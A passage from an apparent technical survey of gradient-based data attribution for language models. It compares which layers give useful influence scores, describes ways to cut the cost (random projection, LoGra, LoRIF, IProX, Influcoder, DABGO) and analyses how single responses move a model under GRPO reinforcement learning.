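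The theorem shows only that such a validation example exists. If the validation example's gradient on the second weight were −0.5, the scores would be −0.5 and 1.5, and adding the weight would reduce the difference to 2. So we can't tell from the ratio whether a weight belongs in the score.

A more general objection comes from influence functions. At the minimum of the average loss, the samples' gradients cancel completely in every layer, yet removing a sample still moves the minimum. A weight that hardly moves during training can therefore still matter a great deal when one sample is removed.

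Vitel and Chhabra also measured the ratio in three language models. The embeddings had the lowest average ratio, as Yeh and colleagues had predicted, but the ratio was infinite for some individual embedding weights. The correlation between the ratio and the accuracy of models retrained on filtered data was between −0.3 and 0.3 for the layers of each model, so the ratio did little to help choose a layer.

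To compare layers directly, they used eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with up to 4,500 training samples from each. The procedure was:

1. Flip the labels of 20 per cent of the training samples.
2. Fine-tune the model on the corrupted data with LoRA, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.
3. Score every training sample against 500 validation samples, separately for the embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the classification head, which is the final layer that outputs the label.
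4. Remove the 30 per cent of samples with the lowest scores, retrain from the original model, and measure accuracy on 500 test samples.

They repeated this with ten random seeds on RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral 7B. They scored samples with gradient dot products at a single checkpoint, with cosines, and with DataInf, which approximates the inverse curvature.

A layer's score for a training sample also depends on how we combine its scores for the 500 validation samples. These scores are usually averaged, but a few extreme values can dominate the average. Suppose sample M scores −5 on three validation samples and +20 on a fourth, while sample N scores +1 on all four. M's average is 1.25 and N's is 1, so ranking by the average would remove N first, even though M harms the model's performance on three of the four validation samples.

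Vitel and Chhabra propose voting instead. For each validation sample, the training sample with the lowest score gets k votes, the next lowest gets k − 1, and so on down to zero. They then remove the samples with the most votes. With k = 1, M gets three votes and N gets one. In the main experiments, k equals the number of samples to remove.

The table shows the test accuracy of Mistral 7B, averaged over the eight datasets. Removing samples at random gave 73.6 per cent. Removing all the samples with flipped labels and some random clean ones gave 81.9 per cent, which is roughly the best that filtering could achieve.

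| Layers used for the score | Dot product, average | Dot product, votes | DataInf, average | DataInf, votes | Cosine, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 74.2 | 77.6 | – | – | 74.0 |
| Layers 0–7 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 74.9 | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| Layers 8–15 | 73.3 | 78.2 | 75.7 | 78.3 | 74.5 |
| Layers 16–23 | 70.8 | 77.7 | 72.1 | 77.6 | 70.9 |
| Layers 24–31 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 69.7 | 77.5 | 68.7 |
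| Classification head | 70.2 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 77.1 | 65.9 |

With averaging, scores from the first half of the model beat random removal in most cases, while scores from the last layers and the head do worse than random. The head is also the worst layer for cosines, which ignore gradient length, so its long gradients can't fully explain its weakness.

Voting removes almost all of the difference between layers. Dot products from the head reach 77.7 per cent, higher than any layer reaches with averaging, so much of the last layer's apparent weakness on this model came from averaging. Voting also ignores validation samples that the model gets wrong, but this can't explain the gain, because another of Vitel and Chhabra's methods, which adds up each sample's ranks, ignores them too and does about as well as averaging. However, voting made cosine scores worse on Mistral and lowered accuracy on some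 datasets with the smaller models.

The embeddings stayed frozen during fine-tuning, so no sample could change the model through them. Yet using the dot products of their gradients still found enough flipped labels to do slightly better than random removal. A layer's gradient can therefore be a useful description of a sample even if training doesn't change that layer.

The other models don't all follow Mistral's pattern. Vitel and Chhabra report each layer's win rate, the share of its comparisons with other layers in which it led to higher accuracy. With cosines on Qwen, the two middle groups of layers won about 60 per cent of the time and the head won 18 per cent. On RoBERTa-Large, the embeddings worked best for dot products, and the last group of attention layers worked best for DataInf. On Llama-3.2-1B, no layer group clearly beat random removal in the main comparison. Many mislabelled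 samples had high scores and were therefore counted as helpful. Vitel and Chhabra think this may be because the model has fewer layers.

Retraining for every combination of layer and method takes a lot of compute, so they also propose a measure that takes less, the noise detection rate. This is the share of all flipped labels that fall into the removed 30 per cent, so random removal would score about 30 per cent. For averaged scores, its correlation with accuracy after retraining was between 0.4 and 0.7. With voting on Mistral, the correlation was 0.8 to 0.9 for every method except cosine, where it was 0.4. The measure requires known errors, which an experimenter can create by flipping some labels. By this measure, the best scores usually came from one of the two LoRA matrices attached to the attention values, the vectors that attention copies from one position to another.

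Flipped labels are an unusually simple kind of error, and all of these tasks are classification, so Vitel and Chhabra also tested text generation with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral 7B. The training data contained several categories of grammar or mathematics exercises, and a good score had to rank samples from the target's category highest. The best layers varied, but were generally around 20 to 24, out of 28 in Qwen and 32 in Mistral. The early layers did worse, and results usually dropped again in the last few attention layers. The best layers for Mistral were later than in the mislabelling test. Since the model and the type of score were largely the same, the task evidently affects which layers work best.

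### Retrieving a reworded sample

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested layers without retraining. They took 988 prompts and answers from the fine-tuning data of AMD-OLMo-1B-SFT, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and had another model paraphrase them. They then tried to identify each paraphrase's original among five candidates by picking the one whose gradient had the highest cosine with the paraphrase's gradient. The other four candidates were the training samples with the most similar wording. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. In a harder version, only the prompt was paraphrased, and the fine-tuned model wrote a new answer to it.

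Hinterleitner and colleagues divided the model into 113 weight matrices: the embeddings and seven matrices in each of the 16 layers. The table shows the accuracy for each type of matrix, averaged over the layers. The gate, up and down matrices belong to the part of a layer that transforms each position separately, and the other four belong to attention.

| Gradient used | Paraphrased answer | New answer by the model |
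|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Embeddings | 0.993 | 0.231 |
| Gate | 0.992 | 0.256 |
| Up | 0.991 | 0.247 |
| Down | 0.993 | 0.235 |
| Attention output | 0.992 | 0.245 |
| Attention query | 0.976 | 0.255 |
| Attention key | 0.916 | 0.208 |
| Attention value | 0.980 | 0.198 |

The first version is too easy to show differences between most of the matrices. In the second, the full gradient was right for 21.8 per cent of the 988 queries, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing given a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The attention values, whose LoRA matrices were good at exposing flipped labels, did no better than chance here. The pattern by depth also differs from the one in the mislabelling test, with the first and last layers doing best on average and the middle layers worst.

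Hinterleitner and colleagues then combined matrices with a greedy search, which adds whichever matrix improves retrieval most at each step. Dot products add up across matrices, so they had to calculate each matrix's dot products only once. This took about four hours, and the search itself took a few minutes. With less than 5 per cent of the parameters, the chosen set reached an accuracy of 0.998 on paraphrases. On the model's own answers, a small set reached about 0.36, and adding more matrices lowered the accuracy towards that of the full gradient.

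The search maximises accuracy on the same queries used to evaluate it, so 0.36 may be somewhat too high. A test on new queries would show how much of the gain carries over.

They also compressed the full gradient with a random projection. At 1 per cent of the original size, the compressed gradients gave nearly the same cosines as the full ones on paraphrases, with an agreement of about 0.999. But the compressed gradients retrieved originals less accurately than the greedy selection did, because they also reproduced the full gradient's weaknesses.

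When the full gradient fails on a newly written answer, its scores may not be wrong. The test assumes that the original sample influenced the answer most, which is a much safer assumption for paraphrases. The model could have learned what it wrote in a new answer from other fine-tuning samples or from pretraining. These answers are also much longer than the prompts, with a median of 369 tokens compared with 21, so most of the tokens that determine the gradient may have little to do with the original sample.

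### Selecting data with a single layer

When the purpose is to choose training data, the layer should respond to what a sample teaches and not to its exact wording. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, look for such a layer before they score any training data. They reword each validation example several times without changing its content, and compute the Adam update that each version would cause in every layer. A layer's score is:

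layer score = average update length − 0.7 × variation between rewordings

Both terms are in standard deviations from the average layer. A layer whose updates are 1.5 standard deviations longer than average and whose variation is 0.5 above average scores 1.5 − 0.35 = 1.15. A layer with 2 for both scores only 0.6, because its long updates depend too much on the wording. The method, called CIGA, uses only the layer with the highest score.

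Across five benchmarks, the chosen layer was always near the middle, between layers 12 and 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and between layers 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. To check the layer score, Gu and colleagues used every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B in turn to select data for the MMLU exam questions, then trained a model on each selection. The score peaked near layer 15, and the accuracy of the trained models peaked in the same region. This is the most direct evidence for the score, but it comes from one model and one benchmark.

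The experiment compared CIGA with LESS and TracIn, which both used gradients from all layers. Each method picked the top 5 per cent of a large collection, once for each of five wordings of the validation data. The overlap between two selections is the number of samples in both divided by the number in at least one. If two selections of 100 samples each share 70, the overlap is 70/130, or 54 per cent.

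| Method | Overlap, LLaMA-2-7B | Accuracy, LLaMA-2-7B | Overlap, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | – | 45.7 | – | 72.4 |
| TracIn, all layers | 49.1 | 46.2 | 35.7 | 72.2 |
| LESS, all layers | 48.2 | 46.4 | 40.0 | 73.0 |
| CIGA, one layer only | 56.4 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 73.3 |
| CIGA with text similarity | 58.3 | 47.8 | 48.7 | 73.4 |

The full version of CIGA also uses a separate model to rank samples by how similar their text is to the validation data, so the row without this addition is the relevant one for the choice of layer. Using the gradient of one middle layer gave more stable selections than using the whole gradient, and the resulting models were slightly more accurate. The accuracy gain over LESS was 0.8 points on LLaMA and 0.3 on Qwen, which is small compared with the variation between runs on some of the benchmarks.

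Stability alone is weak evidence that scores are faithful, because a method that always picked the same samples, whatever the target, would have 100 per cent overlap and be useless. Gu and colleagues also chose the layer for its stability under rewording, so the higher overlap partly confirms that the selection criterion worked as intended. The independent evidence comes from the accuracy results.

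The number of layers seems to matter little. When Gu and colleagues averaged the scores of the top three or five layers, average accuracy changed by no more than 0.22 points. Using one layer also doesn't explain why CIGA needs less compute than LESS. CIGA took 21.4 GPU-hours and LESS took 74.1, but LESS computed gradients at four checkpoints and CIGA at only one. Gradients took LESS 70 hours, so one checkpoint would take about 17.5, slightly less than CIGA's 20.

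### What the tests support together

Which layer gives the most faithful scores depends on what the scores have to predict. SALT is meant to reduce cancellation in the training step, which changes all the layers, so the full gradient is the right reference. The output-layer gradient is a usable approximation of it, but its error grows for layers further below the output.

For tracing or filtering training data, the full gradient gives only an estimate of a sample's influence, and often not the best one. On Mistral, filtering by dot products averaged over all layers gave an accuracy of 70.2 per cent, below the 73.6 per cent from random removal. A proxy that correlates highly with the full gradient may therefore still miss harmful samples.

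The evidence against the last layer is strongest for classifiers with averaged scores. It doesn't directly apply to language models that generate text, because neither study that retrained models on filtered data tested the output layer of such a model. The correlation of 0.71 can't replace that test, since it concerns gradient similarity, not the effect of removing a sample.

Middle layers are a sensible first choice for selecting fine-tuning data and have often been good at finding errors. But they were the weakest layers for retrieving samples from a model's own answers, and the best layers for Mistral varied by task. It is therefore worth testing several layers, and several ways of combining the scores, on a small set of samples with known errors or origins. On Mistral, the way scores were combined made more difference than the choice of layer.

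## How can the cost be cut without dropping layers?

Leaving out layers saves computation, but the scores then omit part of the change that a sample makes. Researchers can instead keep all or nearly all the layers and compress the gradients, compute them on a smaller model, train another model to predict the scores, or replace per-sample gradients with differences in loss.

### Random projection

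A random projection turns a gradient with p entries into k numbers by multiplying it with a k × p matrix P of random entries. If the entries are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/k, the projection preserves dot products on average:

average of (P g) · (P g′) = g · g′

The gradients (3, 1) and (1, 2) have a dot product of 5. Projecting both onto a single row of random signs turns each into one number. If the two signs are equal, the gradients become 4 and 3, or −4 and −3, and their product is 12. If the signs differ, the product is −2. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 5. Matching entries always contribute 3×1 + 1×2 = 5, because a sign times itself is 1. The mismatched products, 3×2 and 1×1, together add 7 when the signs are equal and subtract 7 when they differ.

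One row is therefore off by 7 every time. A projection with k rows averages k such estimates, so the typical error falls to 7/√k, or 0.7 with 100 rows and 0.07 with 10,000. Nobody needs to compress two numbers, but the error shrinks in the same way for gradients with billions of entries. *Asymmetric Random Projections* (2019) gives a general upper limit on the variance, ((g · g′)² + |g|² |g′|²)/k, which depends on the gradients' lengths but not on the number of parameters. If we divide the projected dot product by the original lengths, the variance is (1 + ρ²)/k, where ρ is the true cosine, as *Node Similarities under Random Projections* (2024) shows. For nearly orthogonal gradients this gives:

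| Projected dimension k | Typical error in the cosine |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 |
| 65,536 | 0.004 |

A true cosine of 0.02 is smaller than the typical error at k = 1,000 but five times as large as the error at k = 65,536. Halving the error takes four times the storage.

*Influcoder* measured how well projection preserves rankings, using LoRA gradients from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For individual queries, the rank correlation with the uncompressed scores was 0.955 at 8,192 dimensions and 0.974 at 65,536. When each sample's scores were averaged over all queries, the correlations were 0.980 and 0.991.

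These results concern plain gradient products. The usual mathematical justification for projection, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, covers distances between vectors and says nothing about inverting a projected curvature matrix. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, prove that without damping, k must be at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which in large models is typically close to the number of training samples. With a damping term λ, the required k instead grows with the effective dimension:

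effective dimension = sum over eigenvalues of eigenvalue / (eigenvalue + λ)

A curvature matrix with eigenvalues of 99, 9 and a thousand of 0.001 has rank 1,002. With damping of λ = 1, its effective dimension is only 2.9, because each weak direction then contributes almost nothing. In tests on small image classifiers, Hu and colleagues found that a projection dimension of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough. They also found that the damping with the smallest projection error wasn't the one that best predicted the results of retraining.

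### TRAK and LoGra

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the trained model as approximately linear in its parameters. Each sample's gradient then acts as the input to a logistic regression, a simple classifier with a good known formula for the effect of leaving one sample out. TRAK first projects the gradients to k dimensions, so the matrix it has to invert is only k × k, or about 17 million entries when k = 4,096. It also averages the scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

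The projection matrix is hard to store for large models. With 8 billion parameters and a projected dimension of about 4,000, it would take up 128 terabytes. Park and colleagues wrote an optimised routine for the projection, but Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, still ran out of GPU memory when they tried TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters.

Their own method, LoGra, uses the fact that a linear layer's gradient is a sum of outer products of error signals e and inputs a. It projects the two vectors separately:

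P_out (e aᵀ) P_inᵀ = (P_out e) (P_in a)ᵀ

This gives the projected gradient without building the full one. For the Qwen2.5-7B layer with 3,584 inputs and 18,944 outputs, projecting the flattened gradient to 4,096 numbers would need a matrix of 278 billion entries. Projecting the input and output sides to 64 numbers each also gives 4,096 numbers, but the two matrices have only 1.4 million entries in total. For the 8-billion-parameter model, LoGra's matrices take up about 1 gigabyte in total. LoGra attaches a small extra path to each layer, with a matrix of zeros in the middle. The zeros leave the model's output unchanged, and the gradient of that middle matrix is the projected gradient.

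The saving reduces accuracy. Suppose two single-token samples have the same input to a layer but orthogonal error signals, so their gradients have a cosine of zero. A direct projection to 4,096 numbers estimates this cosine with a typical error of 0.016. With 64 numbers per side, the typical error in the error signals' cosine is about 1/√64, or 0.125. The inputs are identical, so multiplying by their cosine of 1 doesn't reduce this error. Errors in different layers partly average out in the total. Under the guarantees of Hu and colleagues, halving the error takes 16 times the storage with a two-sided projection and four times with an ordinary one.

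Choe and colleagues used LoGra to score a billion tokens of web text for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared it with EK-FAC, which uses full gradients and therefore has to recompute all of them for every batch of queries. EK-FAC scored 12 pairs of training and query texts per second, while LoGra scored 79,000 from stored gradients, about 6,500 times as many. LoGra's rate excludes the first pass over the data, which takes about 59 GPU-hours at its reported speed, but EK-FAC would have needed 11,300 GPU-hours for just 256 queries. LoGra's stored gradients filled 3.5 terabytes. On benchmarks small enough to allow retraining, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

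Two-sided projection has since become common. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) ran three influence methods on compressed gradients from GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Other work makes the projection faster. *GraSS* (2025) uses a matrix of mostly zeros and skips the zero entries of the gradient, and *FlashSketch* (2026) speeds up that step by a factor of up to 3.2 with no loss of attribution quality. *Traceprop* (2026) applies such sparse matrices to both sides of every layer's gradient, which still gives the correct dot product on average.

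### Storing factors of the gradients

LoGra spends most of each query's time reading stored gradients from disk. LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, replaces each layer's projected gradient, a d₁ × d₂ matrix, with the product of two narrow matrices that have c columns each. With c = 1, a 64 × 64 gradient shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 128.

Replacing a sample's gradient with a single outer product loses nothing when the sample has one token, because the gradient already has that form. For longer samples, it is an approximation. The two-token sample from the section on layers has a gradient with rows (1, 2) and (1, 0), and its dot product with the other sample's gradient is 6. The best approximation by a single outer product keeps 87 per cent of the gradient's squared length and gives a dot product of 5.24.

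Li and colleagues found that, for a given amount of storage, projecting to a larger dimension and keeping one outer product gave better scores than projecting to a smaller dimension and keeping more of each gradient.

A larger dimension creates another problem, because LoGra also inverts a curvature matrix for each layer. For a projected dimension of 150,000, that matrix takes up more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF keeps only the r directions in which the training gradients are strongest. If σᵢ is the strength of direction i, and gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the two gradients' components along it, the score is:

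score = (1/λ) × [g · g′ − sum over i of σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) × gᵢ g′ᵢ]

The formula starts from the plain dot product and removes most of the contribution of strong directions, where other samples would largely undo a sample's effect on the parameters. When r = 0, the formula reduces to the dot product.

The table compares LoRIF with LoGra on three models. For GPT-2, quality is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted outputs and those of retrained models. For the larger models, it is the tail-patch score, which measures how much the probability of the query's answer rises after one training step on the top-ranked samples, in per cent. Query time covers 487 queries for GPT-2 and 1,000 for the others.

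| Model and training samples | Method | Storage (GiB) | Query time (s) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 233,000 | LoGra | 144 | 56 | 0.214 |
| | LoRIF | 17 | 26 | 0.207 |
| Olmo 3 7B, 2.2 million | LoGra | 1,639 | 782 | 0.546 |
| | LoRIF, small | 81 | 36 | 0.495 |
| | LoRIF, large | 647 | 470 | 0.986 |
| Apertus 70B, 3.8 million | LoGra | 1,815 | 1,088 | 0.177 |
| | LoRIF, small | 334 | 223 | 0.262 |
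| | LoRIF, large | 1,335 | 844 | 0.391 |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the full gradients would take up roughly 1.5 million times as much space as the smaller LoRIF version. The largest reported reduction relative to LoGra, a factor of 20 on Olmo 3, came with a slightly lower tail-patch score, though the difference was within the margin of error. This score measures the effect of one more training step, not the effect of removing a sample.

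LoRIF doesn't make the gradients any faster to compute. Its first pass for the 70-billion-parameter model took 186 to 200 hours on two GPUs, compared with 180 for LoGra, even though Li and colleagues cut each sample to 512 tokens.

### Smaller stand-in models

The first pass takes less compute if a smaller model computes the gradients. One option is a smaller model from the same family, though it may respond to the data differently than the target model does. IProX, a method by Chen and colleagues, instead builds the smaller model from the target model by replacing each weight matrix with the product of two narrower ones.

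Standard compression minimises the error in the weights, which doesn't necessarily preserve influence. Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 2, and there is room for only one of these weights. Standard compression keeps the 3. But if the second input is typically ten times as large as the first, dropping the 2 changes the layer's output much more than dropping the 3 would. IProX therefore counts errors more heavily in directions where the inputs and error signals are typically larger. It then briefly trains the stand-in to match the target model's gradients and predictions. Building the stand-in uses 1 per cent of the candidate data.

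Chen and colleagues used each stand-in to select the top 5 per cent of a set of instructions, then trained the target model on the selection. The table shows average accuracy on MMLU, BBH and TydiQA.

| Target model | Selected by the target itself | Off-the-shelf smaller model | Smallest IProX | Largest IProX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.1 | 47.4 (1B) | 47.5 (1.3B) | 49.0 (2.5B) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.2 | 44.1 (1B) | 45.7 (1.6B) | 47.1 (3B) |
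| Qwen3 4B | 64.7 | 63.8 (1.7B) | 64.2 (1.5B) | 65.3 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.2 | 59.1 (1.5B) | 60.4 (3.3B) | 61.6 (5.8B) |

IProX beat the off-the-shelf model in every family, but its smallest version was smaller than the off-the-shelf model only for Qwen3. On Llama, the smallest version led by just 0.2 points. Scoring the data took about 90 minutes with the full Llama model, 40 with the off-the-shelf model, and 43 to 51 with IProX, including the time to build it.

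In three of the four families, the largest stand-in selected better data than the target model did. This is useful, but it means we can't use accuracy after training to judge how faithfully a stand-in reproduces the target's scores. *Influcoder* left IProX out of its comparison because IProX's scores tracked the target's LoRA-gradient scores too poorly. This is only partly a fair test, since IProX is designed to reproduce scores from the full weights, not from LoRA matrices.

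Compression also has limits. Chen and colleagues leave the embedding and output layers uncompressed and exclude them from the scores. They also cite evidence that model quality drops sharply once the rank falls below about 10 per cent of its original value.

### Training an encoder to predict the scores

*Influcoder* avoids computing gradients for most of the data. It first computes LoRA gradients on the target model for a few thousand samples, and the cosines between the gradients of candidates and queries. It then trains a small encoder, which turns each text into a single vector, so that the cosines between these vectors reproduce the ranking given by the gradient cosines. Scoring a new sample takes one pass through the encoder. The smallest version has 68 million parameters and stores 512 numbers per sample.

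LoGra took 35 times as long to process the same samples with Qwen3-4B as the target, and 18 times as long with a 1.7-billion-parameter stand-in. The next table compares a larger encoder with LESS on Pythia-1B. The toxicity tasks are to find 66 toxic examples among about 10,000, scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The last task is to find training samples that state a given fact, scored by the share found in the top 50.

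| Task | Influcoder | LESS | Encoder before training | Influcoder time + set-up (s) | LESS time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, heterogeneous data | 0.646 | 0.659 | 0.544 | 126 + 247 | 4,801 |
| Toxicity, homogeneous data | 0.714 | 0.758 | 0.554 | 125 + 351 | 4,727 |
| Facts | 0.460 | 0.499 | 0.279 | 7 + 462 | 2,607 |

Influcoder is modestly less accurate than LESS, but it was 6 to 13 times as fast, including set-up, and its speed advantage grows with the amount of data. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, Influcoder's total time, including set-up, fell below that of LESS on the 1.7-billion-parameter stand-in after about 7,100 samples, and below that of LoGra on the same stand-in after 25,000.

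The encoder works only on data similar to its training data. When it was trained on one set of instructions, its rank correlation with the gradient scores was 0.60 on that kind of data and 0.06 on general web text. A new data source therefore requires computing new gradients and training a new encoder.

### Differences in loss instead of gradients

To first order, influence is symmetric. If a gradient step on a training sample lowers the loss of an output, a step of the same size on the output lowers the sample's loss by the same amount, because both effects depend on the dot product of the two gradients. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses this symmetry in a method called DABGO, which moves the model in both directions along the gradient of one output and compares the training samples' losses under the two resulting models.

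Let g′ be the gradient of the output's loss, and let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of a training sample's loss. For one plain gradient step of size α in each direction, the sample's loss becomes:

after descent = loss − α (g · g′) + ½ α² (g′ᵀ H g′) − …

after ascent = loss + α (g · g′) + ½ α² (g′ᵀ H g′) + …

The original loss and the curvature terms cancel when we subtract:

after descent − after ascent = −2α (g · g′) + terms of order α³

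The calculation needs the gradient of only the output. Each training sample needs just two forward passes, one through each model.

In the toy model with three equally likely tokens, g · g′ = −1/3 when the output is token a and the training sample is token b. For this case, the table compares a move in one direction with the difference between moves in both directions.

| Move size α | Descent only, predicted | Descent only, actual | Difference, predicted | Difference, actual |
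|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0333 | 0.0345 | 0.0667 | 0.0667 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.453 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.38 |

At a move size of 1, the actual change exceeds the prediction by 36 per cent for descent alone but by only 3 per cent for the difference.

Unlike this simple version, DABGO divides each entry of the output's gradient by that parameter's average squared gradient over the training data. For small moves, the result is proportional to an influence function with a diagonal curvature matrix rather than to the plain dot product. DABGO also takes ten steps in each direction. Descent makes the output more probable and tends to shrink its gradient, while ascent does the reverse, so after large moves the two models no longer lie at opposite points around the original and the curvature terms don't cancel. The score then measures how a sample's loss responds when the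 model learns or forgets the output, which a single dot product can't express.

Finally, DABGO takes the absolute value of the difference. In the toy example, token b scores half as high as token a for influence on the output a, even though training on b makes a less likely.

The tests compare DABGO with other retrieval methods, not with exact gradient products, so the size of the approximation error is unknown. They do support using both ascent and descent. On a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, one training step on the top three samples chosen this way changed the output's probability by 101 per cent on average, compared with 83 per cent for samples chosen by ascent alone and 23 per cent for descent alone.

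DABGO saves more memory than computation. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so two forward passes take about two thirds as much computation as one gradient, which needs a forward and a backward pass. But LoGra can reuse a stored gradient for every later query, while DABGO has to go through the whole training set again for each new output.

### What each method gives up

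In the table, k is the projected dimension, d₁ × d₂ is the size of a layer's projected gradient and c is the number of columns that LoRIF keeps.

| Method | What it computes | What it stores per training sample | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | Projected gradients from several trained models | k numbers per model | Precision, and use on very large models |
| LoGra | Layer inputs and error signals, projected separately | d₁ × d₂ numbers per layer | More precision for the same storage |
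| LoRIF | LoGra's gradients, split into factors | c × (d₁ + d₂) numbers per layer | Weaker parts of each gradient and of the curvature |
| IProX | Gradients of a compressed copy of the model | The copy's gradients, if reused | The target's exact gradients, and the embedding and output layers |
| Influcoder | One vector per text from a small encoder | 512 numbers in the smallest version | Accuracy on unfamiliar data, and curvature |
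| DABGO | Each sample's loss under two altered models | Nothing that later queries can reuse | The sign of the influence, and speed with many queries |

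## How much does one sampled response move the model in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a response's effect on the model depends on its gradient multiplied by its advantage. The other responses to the same prompt can undo much of the resulting movement.

### The influence formula with an advantage

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive how a training step on one response changes the log-probability of another answer, which may belong to a different prompt:

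change in log-probability ≈ η × A × (g · g′)

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage of the response, and g and g′ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. This is the one-step estimate for fixed training examples, multiplied by the advantage.

A gradient step on a response with a positive advantage makes answers with similar gradients more likely, while a negative advantage makes them less likely, even if they are correct. Suppose a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, and its gradient has a dot product of 50 with that of a correct answer that differs only in the last line. At a step size of 0.001, the correct answer's log-probability falls by 0.029, so it becomes about 3 per cent less likely. Answers whose gradients have a negative dot product with the wrong response's gradient become more likely.

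The dot product takes a lot of computation for a large model, so Nguyen and colleagues measure the change in log-probability directly. Dividing the size of this change by η and by the largest possible advantage gives a lower bound on the size of the dot product. This works for a step on a single response. In a batch, the effects of many responses can cancel, so a small change doesn't mean the dot products are small.

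Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they had the original model write four answers to each prompt, and they then tracked how the log-probabilities of these answers changed. As training went on, each update changed the log-probabilities more, and the correct answers increasingly lost probability. They call this negative interference. The model's accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but after about 300 steps it solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than the original model did.

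Interference between problems is not the only possible cause of a falling log-probability, since training can also favor one correct solution over another to the same problem. Suppose the original model gives two correct solutions a probability of 0.25 each, and training changes these to 0.80 and 0.02. The chance of a correct answer rises from 0.50 to 0.82, but the average log-probability of the two solutions falls by 0.68. The decline in the number of problems solved within 256 attempts is therefore better evidence that some problems became harder for the model.

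### Why a response's own gradient overstates its effect

When the other answer is the response itself, the formula predicts a change of η × A × |g|². Under GRPO, this is usually a poor estimate of the response's actual change, because the model trains on the whole group at once.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, because GRPO measures every reward from the group's mean. Chang and colleagues use this to split the update. Let ḡ be the average gradient of the G responses and δᵢ the difference between response i's gradient and that average. Then:

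update = (1/G) × sum of Aᵢgᵢ = (1/G) × (sum of Aᵢ) × ḡ + (1/G) × sum of Aᵢδᵢ

The first term is zero, so any component that all the gradients share cancels and only the differences move the model.

Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong responses, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table uses a model with two parameters and a step size of 0.1. Both columns of changes are first-order estimates.

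| Response | Advantage | Gradient | Change from its own term | Change from the whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 1 | +1 | (4, 2) | +0.500 | +0.10 |
| Correct 2 | +1 | (4, −1) | +0.425 | −0.05 |
| Wrong 1 | −1 | (4, 1) | −0.425 | +0.05 |
| Wrong 2 | −1 | (4, −2) | −0.500 | −0.10 |

The average gradient, (4, 0), accounts for 86 per cent of the gradients' total squared length but contributes nothing to the update, which is (0, 0.5) before multiplying by the step size. A response's own term overstates the size of the change by a factor of at least five and has the wrong sign for two of the four responses. The second correct response becomes less likely because, after subtracting the average gradient, its gradient points in the same direction as the second wrong response's.

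Removing a response has yet another effect, because the advantages of the remaining responses change. Without the second correct response, the advantages become 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and the update becomes (0, 1.18). Including that response therefore shortens the update by more than half, which can't be inferred from its own term in the sum, (1, −0.25).

For rewards of 0 and 1, there is a simpler way to write the update. If a fraction p of the group is correct, then before the division by the standard deviation:

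update = p(1 − p) × (average gradient of correct responses − average gradient of wrong responses)

In the example, this is 0.25 × (0, 1), and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives (0, 0.5) again. A prompt's responses therefore move the model in a single direction, no matter how many there are.

The cancellation can be useful because it makes the update less noisy. If the model samples from its current distribution, the log-probability gradients of all the responses it could write average to zero, because their probabilities always add up to one. A component shared by a small group of responses is therefore largely due to chance. Reinforcement learning methods subtract a baseline, here the group's mean reward, to reduce this noise.

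In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) check whether GRPO's normalisation changes the direction of the expected update. Subtracting the group's mean is the same as subtracting the mean of the other responses and multiplying by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, so it changes only the update's length. Dividing by the standard deviation also preserves the direction when rewards are 0 and 1, but may not with other rewards. In their counterexample, three equally likely answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The correct direction in the logits is (−4, −1, 5), but normalising groups of two gives (−1, 0, 1).

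### Do larger groups add anything?

Chang and colleagues argue that cancellation limits the benefit of sampling more responses. They measure it in two ways. The participation ratio, introduced in the section on choosing layers, estimates how many independent directions the gradients cover. The effective sample size compares the length of the combined update with the lengths of its parts:

effective sample size = |sum of Aᵢgᵢ|² / sum of |Aᵢgᵢ|²

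This equals the number of responses if all the terms are identical, equals 1 if they are perpendicular, and is close to 0 if they mostly cancel. The four responses in the table have a participation ratio of 1.3 and an effective sample size of 0.05.

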